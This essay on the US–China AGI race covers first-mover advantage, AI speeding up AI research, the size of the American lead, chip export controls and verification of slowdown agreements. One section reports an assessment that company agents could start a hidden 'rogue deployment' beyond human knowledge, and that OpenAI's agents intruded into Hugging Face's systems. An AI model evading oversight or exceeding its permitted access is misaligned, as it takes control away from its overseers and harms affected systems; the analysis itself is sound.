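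In most other fields, a country has to change a great deal before a new technology makes it stronger. Mitre cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz's history of military innovation as evidence that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it. With AGI, armed forces would have to reconsider how far to centralise command, and whether to buy a few precise weapons or many cheaper ones. An OpenAI paper on international security similarly argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons.

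In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), CNAS argues that whether the United States or China built AGI, the country would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives. That might not always work. CNAS also advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which makes sense only if a country can recover from coming second.

How much a lead in reaching AGI matters depends on how long adoption takes. Suppose one country gets AGI six months before the other, and both then adopt it at the same steady rate. If adoption takes ten years, the leader is never more than 5 percentage points ahead, but if it takes six months, the leader finishes as the follower starts.

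Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect something much closer to the slow case. They think AI will transform society, but at a pace set more by how fast people and organisations change than by progress in capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the underlying view a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. Those technologies changed nearly everything without giving their first users control of the world.

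One reply to the comparison with electricity is that AGI might redesign a factory or retrain its staff, which electricity could not do. Kapoor and colleagues say many chief executives of AI companies believe superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks, and they call this belief technological determinism. A fair test of whether AGI would remove the obstacles to its own use is the time between a model's release and its routine use in hospitals, power companies or armies. If that time falls sharply as models improve, a short lead is worth more than Kapoor and colleagues think.

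### When a lead grows and when it fades

A small lead could still become decisive if it helped the leader pull further ahead. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) uses simulations with a wide range of assumptions to examine when this would happen. In some simulations the early lead shrinks, because technology spreads to the follower or because the leader cannot build new capital quickly enough to exploit its position. In others this feedback passes a critical threshold, and even a modest lead grows into extreme economic dominance.

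Such feedback can come from AI that improves itself, but it can also come from two more ordinary sources that don't require an intelligence explosion. A country that uses AI widely collects data its developers can learn from, and a country that earns more from AI can spend more on data centres.

A much simpler calculation than RAND's shows why there is a threshold. Let G be the gap between the two countries, f the rate at which feedback widens it each year, and d the rate at which copying and catching up narrow it. After t years the gap is

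$$G(1 + f - d)^t$$

| Feedback (f) | Catching up (d) | Gap at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 40% | 40% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30% | 10 | 25 | 62 |

Fairly small differences in the two rates, f and d, determine whether a lead of 10 nearly vanishes or grows sixfold. Nobody knows either rate for AGI, so confident claims in either direction are hard to defend.

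RAND also finds that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small. In the last row of the table, closing 5 points of the gap at the start makes it 31 points smaller after ten years, while closing 5 points in the fifth year makes it only 12 points smaller. But it is hardest to know in the early years whether the gap will grow. After one year the gap would be 8 points in the first row and 12 in the last, and uncertainty about how good each country's AI is could easily hide that difference. A worried follower therefore has a reason to act before it knows whether it needs to.

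The ordinary kinds of feedback, data and revenue, do not necessarily favour whoever builds AGI first. Both come from use, so a country that built AGI second but spread it through its economy faster might get more of them. This could help China if its emphasis on adoption succeeds.

The general pace of development also affects how much being first is worth, depending on how the follower keeps up. If the follower copies each American model in three months regardless of the American pace, doubling that pace leaves the lead at three months but doubles the gap in capability. A slowdown would shrink that gap. If the follower instead does its own research at the leader's speed and both double their pace, the gap in capability stays the same and the lead in months halves. Records of how long rivals take to match each new model, and whether they do it by copying, would help show which case is closer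 to the truth.

### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The best evidence on self-improvement comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company between August 12 and October 29. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Its only payment from Anthropic was free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse the data.

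METR relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR tentatively attributes 80% of the speedup to AI. If Anthropic is now going 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without its help Anthropic would be going only about 1.2 times as fast. Lorica notes that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the change and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. AI's contribution was probably smaller in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

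This is good evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but much weaker evidence of a runaway process. Suppose a 10% increase in research speed yields better models that add another 5%, those models add another 2.5%, and so on. The total would never exceed 20%. Progress runs away only if each gain leads to another at least as large. A single estimate of the current pace cannot distinguish these cases, but a series could. If METR repeated its work in a year and again found about a twofold speedup, the feedback would look limited. A fourfold speedup would be a strong reason to take the possibility of a decisive lead seriously.

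It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond one company. METR's estimate is lower, at 1.4, when it uses models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for this. The earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. This matters for how much being first is worth, because if AI helps every lab equally, they all speed up and none necessarily pulls ahead.

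Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. A model can get much better at these without improving as fast at running an army's supply lines or judging which experiment is worth doing. Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from properly checking METR's reasoning, though METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

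### Is the danger in the speed or in the capability?

Evidence that advanced AI is dangerous is easier to find than evidence that haste makes it more dangerous. Between March and June 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge. OpenAI's agents have since intruded into Hugging Face's systems, which shows that control is a practical concern.

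These cases show that companies do not fully control their agents. They are only weak evidence about the danger of speed, since a company that took twice as long to build the same agents might have had the same trouble. More reports of misbehaviour would not settle the question either, because companies run more agents every month and may also have become more willing to disclose what goes wrong. If the number of agents rose tenfold and incidents rose fivefold, each agent would be half as likely to cause one. A more useful measure would be incidents per hour of agents' work, compared between models of similar ability that were tested for different lengths of time.

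Advocates of speed can also point to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. Anthropic was probably already developing AI much faster than before, so a rapid pace does not by itself imply a high risk at today's level of capability.

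But METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This is a better argument for caution than the incidents, because mistakes about thresholds are more dangerous at high speed. METR's assessment of the company took 11 weeks. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic could have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about 21 weeks. If evaluations keep taking the same number of weeks while development speeds up, their findings will be increasingly out of date. AI could also speed up evaluation, and if it does so as much as it speeds up research, the findings will be no more out of date than before.

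There is little direct evidence that competition has shortened safety testing. The clearest is the drop in outside testing time that Miles Brundage described, and he blames competition for only part of it. The drop also may not mean testing is less thorough, since a team with good automated tests may learn more in a week than an earlier team did in three months. Stronger evidence would be a company cutting its planned testing after a rival announced a new model. Companies' schedules would contain this information, and the evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside the labs could report it if they had the right to publish what they found.

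Competition has had a more visible effect on what outsiders can learn. Without rivals, Anthropic would have had much less reason to redact METR's assessment. Redacting is not quite the same as skipping a test, and it may even have slowed the race by keeping useful methods from competitors. But it left other researchers less able to judge a finding about risk.

Some argue that haste would also add danger between states. *Against racing to AGI* warns that fast autonomous weapons could attack the systems that control nuclear forces, and that AI might help a country find its opponent's nuclear weapons. Governments would then have to take even ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. Such weapons would be destabilising at any pace, but a race adds to the danger if armed forces deploy them before testing them or before the two governments have agreed on limits.

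Tan describes the most direct way competition could lead to an unsafe system. Good inspections could keep both sides calm while AGI is still far away. But a country that learns its rival has almost succeeded may deploy its own unsafe system because it expects to lose everything otherwise. Inspections would then cause the rush they were meant to prevent, so Tan would combine them with sharing the gains. Patell and Guest similarly fear that foreign governments will become more reckless to keep pace with the United States.

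If that is right, the more a country thinks it would lose by coming second, the more danger it will accept to come first, and the more dangerous haste becomes for everyone.

### What people do when they believe in the prize

A government can act only on what it believes about the value of being first and the danger of speed. Mitre warned senators that perceptions of AGI's feasibility, and of the advantage it would bring, could matter as much as the technology. RAND has some evidence of this from its "Day After" games. Girven, of RAND, counts 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours, which implies about 13 players per session.

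RAND ran the *Two Moonshots* scenario six times. At the start, US intelligence agencies report that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that it regards as AGI, and asks the government for direct support. The players must work out what this means for national security and recommend a response to the president.

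Neither piece of news shows that AGI exists or soon will. The Chinese programme has set a goal and a deadline, and the American company clearly benefits if people believe its claim. Predd and colleagues report that players saw they would have to judge whether the technical claims were true. The players also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI brings a lasting advantage.

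The players' recommendations followed what they already believed. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. Those who worried more about China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's programme or speed up America's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Many players also favoured investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies.

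A government can also act hastily by skipping its usual reviews, which makes it less likely to discover that its intelligence was wrong or that a company had exaggerated. The belief that being first brings a large prize could therefore make a crisis more dangerous even if no lab changed its pace.

The exercises do not prove that belief in a first-mover advantage caused the players' recommendations. RAND did not assign beliefs to the players, and someone who already distrusts China may be more likely both to believe in that advantage and to favour a tough response. There were also only six sessions, and no player faced the consequences of a real decision. Still, RAND's model of the race would predict this pattern, because a government in the model accelerates to gain the advantage it perceives.

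This creates a problem for people who want to warn governments about AI, which Import AI describes as a trap in its discussion of RAND's paper on preventive attack. Fully informing leaders about powerful AI may give them a reason to strike a rival's project, but keeping quiet leaves them unprepared. Rendall and colleagues see the same trade-off in leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such leaders are less likely to start a war over it, but they are also likely to underestimate the risk of losing control.

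A warning about AGI could slow the race or speed it up, depending on whether it proportionally increases the danger leaders see more than the advantage they see in being first. In the earlier example from RAND's model, a country had to be 60% sure that its rival would be cautious before holding back made sense. If a briefing doubled both the advantage and the danger its leaders saw, the figure would still be 60%. If it tripled the advantage they saw but only doubled the danger, they would have to be 90% sure. Someone who wants caution should therefore be wary of stressing how powerful AGI will be without also explaining how uncertain it is that the first country to build it would stay ahead.

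Keeping quiet is probably no longer possible, given what Trump told the United Nations. It would be more useful to find out how firmly officials hold these beliefs and what would change them. CNAS suggests a simulation in which officials would decide when and how to block a Chinese AGI project. The organisers could randomly assign half the groups a briefing in which the follower copies AGI within months, and the other half a briefing in which the lead keeps growing. If both halves made similar recommendations, the link RAND observed would probably be due more to the players' general outlook than to their beliefs about AGI. The same exercise would be harder to arrange with Chinese officials, but each side also needs to know how the other government would respond.

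## How large the American lead is and what a slowdown would cost

American labs that slowed down alone would lose some of their lead over China, so the size of the lead limits how long they could wait. Estimates of the lead range from about two to nine months, depending on which models and abilities researchers compare.

### The gap by different measures

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind on December 3, 2026. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached first. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

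The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. Even though Kimi hasn't changed, the gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so an average over several releases is a better guide. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

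Other researchers test particular abilities. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an Epoch AI index of hacking ability, and the UK's AI Security Institute runs hacking tests of its own in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on how long a task a model can complete. All of these compare open-weight models with closed ones:

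| What the researchers measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average for January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3, October 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
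| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | 7 months |

In the table, open-weight models appear further behind in hacking than in general ability, but the evidence is mixed. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, from China's Z.AI, was about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025. It was closer to the frontier in hacking, where it matched one from February 2026. AISI also found that the hacking gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had been through most of 2025.

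A model half a year behind can still do harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

The size of the measured lead also depends on the index used. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index at its launch, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

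### What the figures miss

The gap between open and closed models only approximates the gap between China and the United States. American companies hold the closed frontier, yet the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind it on Raschka's measure. That lag reflects which models American companies choose to release openly. Chinese companies also keep some models closed, and if any of these is better than Kimi, China is less than three months behind.

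Counting unreleased models could make the gap larger or smaller. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier in private. Suppose an American lab used a model internally for three months before release and Moonshot used its own for one. If the public gap were three months, the private gap would be five. The private gap matters more for a race to AGI, because labs can use unreleased models to build the next ones. The public scores of some American models may also understate their ability. Mozilla notes that Fable 5 was scored as customers receive it, with some requests falling back to another model.

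People who compare the labs as a whole tend to see a larger American lead. Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Brookings puts it at several months or more.

Benchmarks also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of seven to one. In Mitre's example, an American company could deploy the equivalent of a million skilled programmers. With an equally good model and a seventh of the compute, a Chinese company could deploy about 140,000. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably catch up that year, which was a little too early, but it described the capacity to deploy models widely as the real American advantage. A pause in frontier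 training would leave that advantage in place, so the lead in months overstates what the United States would give up.

Chinese companies' use of American technology makes the lead harder to interpret. Parekh lists three kinds of American help that have kept these companies close to the frontier: Nvidia chips smuggled into China, Nvidia chips rented in nearby countries, and the outputs of American models, which Chinese developers use to train their own. To the extent that Parekh is right, a three-month gap is better evidence of how fast China can follow than of how fast it could advance alone.

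### What a wait would cost

Suppose the American frontier stands still for D months while China carries on. Let L be the American lead in months at the start, and let r be China's pace during the wait, relative to the normal pace of the frontier. The remaining lead is

$$L - rD$$

As an illustration, here is what would be left after a wait of three months:

| China's pace during the wait (r) | If the lead was 3 months | If the lead was 7 months |
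|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 months | 5.5 months |
| 1 | Nothing | 4 months |
| 1.4 | China 1.2 months ahead | 2.8 months |

D is the delay to American progress, which can be much shorter than the wait a law requires. In the earlier example, a 90-day wait delayed the frontier by only about one month, because labs kept working with their older models. With a lead of three months and an r of 1, one such wait would leave a lead of two months, and three could eliminate it.

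The evidence on r is thin and conflicting. The average lag has stayed at three or four months since October 2025, which suggests that Chinese developers normally advance about as fast as American ones. If they kept up that pace during a wait, r would be about 1. Mozilla's data imply an r of 1.4, because the length of task that open models can complete doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. That is probably too high to last, because it would eliminate a lag of 4.4 months in less than a year, and Epoch AI's averages show no narrowing so far.

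An estimate based on compute alone would be much lower. In the compute model described earlier, the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, so a country with a seventh as much would advance at about 38% of the frontier's pace. However, national totals exaggerate the difference between individual labs. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* attributes the small Chinese lag partly to both countries dividing their chips many ways.

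Copying may account for much of the rest. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Moonshot built an earlier model by scaling up known kinds of data, algorithms and tools, with far fewer resources than its American rivals had. Following a method that someone else has shown to work takes fewer resources than finding one.

A country that relies on copying also slows down when it runs out of things to copy. Suppose China advances at the normal frontier pace while it is behind, but at only 40% of that pace once it has drawn level. If the United States had a three-month lead and stood still for six months, China would catch up after three months and end up 1.2 months ahead. If China instead did all its own research at full speed, it would end up three months ahead. China's reliance on copying would therefore let it close the gap quickly during a short pause, but limit how far ahead it could get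 during a longer one.

Whether the United States would regain a lost lead also depends on how China is making progress. A steady three-month lag is consistent with two explanations. If China needs three months to copy each American model, the lead would return soon after American labs resumed work. If the two countries do independent research at the same speed, the loss of a month's lead would be permanent.

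Chinese restraint would lower r directly. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that a country considering a pause needs to make a serious effort to get China to pause too. If both countries stopped, r would be zero and the lead would stay the same however long the pause lasted.

### Export controls as a way to lengthen the lead

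Without Chinese restraint, Washington's main way to lower r is to restrict the supply of chips. Much might depend on one product, Nvidia's H200. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but in January 2026 it made it possible to license sales of the H200, which is a generation older. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, calculates that three million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

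That calculation assumes that China would buy American chips. Hart (2026) reports in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that Chinese buyers avoid them even where licences exist, and that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. Buyers may fear that Washington will cut off the supply again, and Beijing has its own reasons to steer orders towards Huawei.

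Weak orders do not mean that China has all the good chips it wants. According to Epoch AI, the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, and developers will continue to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. Smuggling also suggests that demand for Western chips persists. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had complied with the controls. Nobody has a reliable count of the smuggled chips.

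Chinese companies can also rent American chips through the cloud instead of buying them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* pointed out in May 2026 that no rule capped what Chinese customers could rent, even on chips more advanced than the H200. Researchers could estimate how many chips China made and bought, but not how much computing power it rented.

The Commerce Department tried to close this gap with a new rule on November 16. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify their end users. Exporters also need additional licences to sell chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see an unusually high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Even if the rule stops little of the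 trade, the reports on end users could show how much Chinese developers depend on rented chips, which would make r easier to estimate.

Export controls have already made computing more expensive in China. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated in November 2025 that Chinese companies paid about 60% more for it than they would have without sanctions. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. They expect the Chinese centre to remain far behind until at least 2028.

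Parekh, a newsletter writer, suggests that the American lead could grow from between three and six months to nine months, now that Washington and the labs are acting against smuggling, renting and copying at the same time. The next year or so will test this forecast. If the new curbs work as intended but the lead stays near three months, Chinese developers were less dependent on American help than Parekh thinks, and an American pause would use up more of the lead. If the lead grows to nine months, American labs could stop for three months and still be at least six months ahead.

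### Buying time or encouraging self-reliance

Supporters of controls can therefore argue that a longer lead would let the United States be cautious without falling behind China. Anthropic adds that a large lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. The Chinese commerce ministry's hostile reaction to Amodei's September essay suggests otherwise.

Controls would give the labs extra months, but the labs would spend them on safety only if something else, such as a law, made them do so. So far Anthropic has committed itself only to short delays.

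Critics argue that controls help to create the competitor they are meant to hold back. Chinese companies that cannot rely on Nvidia buy from Huawei instead, which gives it money and practice. Geopolitechs argues that if Washington relaxed the controls later, Nvidia might not be able to win back the market, because customers would be used to local suppliers and developers would depend on Chinese software. The weak demand for the H200 gives this some support. But Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, so selling chips freely would probably only delay Chinese self-reliance.

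New controls could also do harm by increasing China's distrust. If they lowered its confidence in American restraint from 65% to 55%, that confidence would fall below the 60% threshold in the earlier example from RAND's model, and a cautious government would start to race. Washington might win back some of that confidence by offering to relax the controls, but that would depend on bargaining.

Many of the drawbacks of chip controls appear later than the benefits. A Chinese lab that can't rent enough chips this month falls behind this year, but a chip factory that Huawei builds in response may take years to produce much. The case for controls is therefore strongest for people who expect AGI soon.

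### Short timelines and long ones

The United States has most of the world's AI chips, but that stock loses importance quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If total capacity grows at the same rate, this is how much of it will already have existed today:

| Time until AGI | Share of computing capacity that already exists |
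|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% |
| 2 years | 16% |
| 5 years | 1% |

If AGI is a year or two away, much of the computing used to build it will run on chips already installed or on order, and the United States has a large advantage in both. If AGI takes five years or more, the outcome depends on who can keep making and powering chips.

In chipmaking, the American advantage looks secure for several years. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's chips will provide about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia's. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, mainly because export controls limit what its factories can do. A shortage of fast memory now holds Huawei back. Epoch AI expects this shortage to ease by 2028, but by then Nvidia should get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory, up from nearly three times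 in 2026. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

In the longer term, Huawei hopes to stack circuits vertically, which could make its chips denser without the most advanced factory equipment. The first AI chip of this kind is due in 2030. China's industry ministry has also set a 2030 target for national AI computing capacity, backed by a planned $532 billion over five years, according to Hart. By comparison, Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in a single year.

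China's clearest long-term advantage is electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast programme of new power plants that could help it narrow the gap in AI. *The Weakest Link*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, estimates that data centres used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours in the United States in 2024 and about 140 in China. China therefore has much more room to add data centres before they strain its electricity supply.

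Electricity can make up for inefficient chips only if there are enough chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Inner Mongolia site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip, and uses 170 megawatts of electricity. Epoch AI expects the site's electricity use to double to 351 megawatts by early 2028, but its computing power to grow by only about three quarters, to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s. China can supply the extra electricity, but the site would still be small by American standards.

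Short timelines favour the United States, and so do timelines that end around 2030, unless the controls fail or Huawei advances much faster than Epoch AI expects. China could be in a considerably better position in the 2030s if its chip factories catch up, because it might then be able to power new data centres faster than the United States. On Kreps's timeline of 15 to 30 years, today's stock of chips would hardly matter.

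If the United States slowed down without China for a few months, it would lose some or all of its lead in models, but China could not build a rival chip industry in that time. A slowdown that lasted a decade, like the one proposed in July 2026, would give China time to build one. The longer the slowdown, the less its supporters can rely on the American lead and the more they need China to slow down too.

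## Whether the two governments could agree to slow down and check it

If American labs slowed down for longer than their lead over China, the United States would need China to slow down too, and each government would want evidence that the other was doing so. In RAND's model, a country should hold back only if its confidence that its rival will also hold back is above g/c. Verification can raise that confidence, but how well it works depends on what the agreement limits.

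### What inspectors would have to measure

The simplest limit is on the size of a training run, because a large run needs so many chips at once. The table shows roughly what it takes to finish a run in 100 days on Nvidia H100s, if they work at 40% of their maximum speed and each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling:

| Computation in the training run | Chips needed | Electricity needed |
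|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOPs | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOPs | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOPs | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |

A training run of 10²⁷ FLOPs, the size David Sacks gave for leading models, would use about as much electricity as 300,000 American homes. That would be very hard to hide at a single site, whereas a run of 10²⁵ would fit in an ordinary commercial building. A high compute threshold would therefore spare small companies and be easier to check.

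Developers could get around a limit on single training runs by improving a finished model through many smaller rounds of training. To prevent this, the two governments could limit the total compute each country uses for AI research. Inspectors would then have to know how many chips each country had and what share of them was used for research rather than serving customers.

The use of AI in AI research is the most likely cause of a sudden takeoff, but it is even harder to measure. Amodei's proposed waiting period would limit only this use, so a company could still sell a new model while waiting to use it to build the next one. From outside a data centre, a model writing code for researchers looks the same as one writing code for customers. Inspectors could tell them apart only from the lab's records or staff.

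### How the checks would work

No method covers everything, and the most revealing ones also expose the most secrets:

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | How ready it is | Secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | A country's total computing power | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is doing | Could start with factory and sales records | The size of the country's stock |
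| Watching data centres from outside | Large sites and their power use | Small sites, and what the computers are doing | In use now | Very few |
| Devices on or near chips | A chip's location, and signs of large training runs | Chips without a device, and tampering | Location checks are fairly simple, but most other devices need development | Models and data, unless the device filters what it reports |
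| Inspections | Violations at declared sites | Undeclared sites | Needs an agreement and trained inspectors | Possibly code, data and customers |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Secret projects, and how labs use AI in research | Small, loyal teams | In use now | Whatever the source knows |

Few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips there. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors stationed outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk checked what left the gates. Inspectors could count chips in a similar way without learning what the buyers planned to do with them. Many of the factories are in Taiwan, whose government Beijing does not recognise, which would complicate inspections.

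Chips that companies have already bought or smuggled are harder to count. Suppose a country owns the equivalent of three million H100s, and inspectors can count them to within 5%. The country could hide 150,000 of them, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOPs in a little over six months. Counting chips can therefore limit the size of a secret project but not rule one out.

Satellites already help researchers estimate the power of large data centres, such as the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Neither government needs the other's permission to use satellites. Electricity use may offer further clues, because a training run can draw full power through the night, when most customers are asleep. But an operator could disguise the pattern by giving idle chips other work, or could spread a 400-megawatt training run over 40 sites connected by fibre-optic cable.

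A device on the chip can give more precise information about where the chip is. A trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. Signals in a fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip smuggled from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore.

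Chips could also store evidence of how they were used. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. An inspector could later retrieve a snapshot and ask the developer to prove which training run had produced it. But neither country would trust a monitor the other had built. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

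Separate devices may be more acceptable because both sides could take them apart before installing them. One kind would sit on the cables between servers. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a model that answers customers can run on a small group. The device could watch for heavy traffic across a data centre, or block it, without reading the contents. This works less well with newer training methods, in which a model spends much of its time producing practice answers and so looks as if it is serving customers.

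RAND's *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Because the layers overlap, a government trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once. But many of the technologies either do not exist yet or are untested against a determined opponent.

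Inspectors are most useful at sites that a country has declared. If 1% of the declared chips were being used to break the rules, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If only 0.1% were, the same chance would require about 3,000 checks. These checks would not find a data centre that the country had not declared, so inspectors would also need the right to visit suspicious sites, and intelligence agencies would have to tell them where to look.

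Insiders are probably the best source on secret projects. If each person who works on one had a 0.5% chance per year of reporting it, a project with 300 people would have a 78% chance of exposure within a year, but a project with 30 people would have only a 14% chance. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so whistleblowing will become less reliable just as the research becomes more dangerous. Whistleblowing would also protect the United States less than China, because someone who reported a Chinese project to foreigners would take a much greater personal risk than most American whistleblowers do.

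### Why small projects and better algorithms are hardest to control

A covert project matters only if it can make enough progress before someone finds it. The compute model used earlier, in which the pace of development rises with the square root of research compute, gives a rough estimate of how much a country could gain by cheating for two years. It leaves out the feedback from better AI models, and it assumes that a secret project can share its results with the country's declared labs.

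| Hidden compute, as a share of normal research compute | Extra progress if the agreement requires a full stop | Extra progress if the agreement requires half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4 months | 0.2 months |
| 5% | 5.4 months | 1.1 months |
| 20% | 10.7 months | 4.1 months |

If everyone else stopped under a moratorium, a country that secretly kept using 5% of its research compute would gain more in two years than Raschka's estimate of the whole American lead. If both countries kept working at half speed instead, the same hidden chips would add little to the cheating country's large declared effort. A slowdown could therefore work despite much more cheating than a moratorium could, but it would also allow a year's worth of normal progress in those two years.

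The result depends on an assumed square root, and it would also be wrong if a small team found a much better method. A new algorithm may begin as a few pages of mathematics, and researchers can often test it on a modest number of chips. Satellites could not detect such work, and inspectors looking for it would have to read a lab's most valuable secrets.

Better algorithms would weaken a compute limit even if nobody cheated. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, as in the earlier example, in five years a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOPs today by running about 9,000 H100s for 100 days on 13 megawatts. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit to prevent the same capability, and each reduction would extend the rules to smaller sites. Without restrictions on research like those in MIRI's proposed treaty, compute limits could probably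 delay dangerous capabilities for some years but not prevent them for decades.

Inspectors also have to work quickly. In the repeated version of RAND's model, an agreement that survived a short delay in detection collapsed when the delay grew. If AI doubles the pace of research, a violation that goes undetected for three months does as much damage as one lasting six months would have done before.

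### The arms control "dead zone"

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic about verification. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is part of almost everything. Inspectors need deep access to tell whether a use is military, but because the technology is so widespread, that access reveals far more than whether a country is complying.

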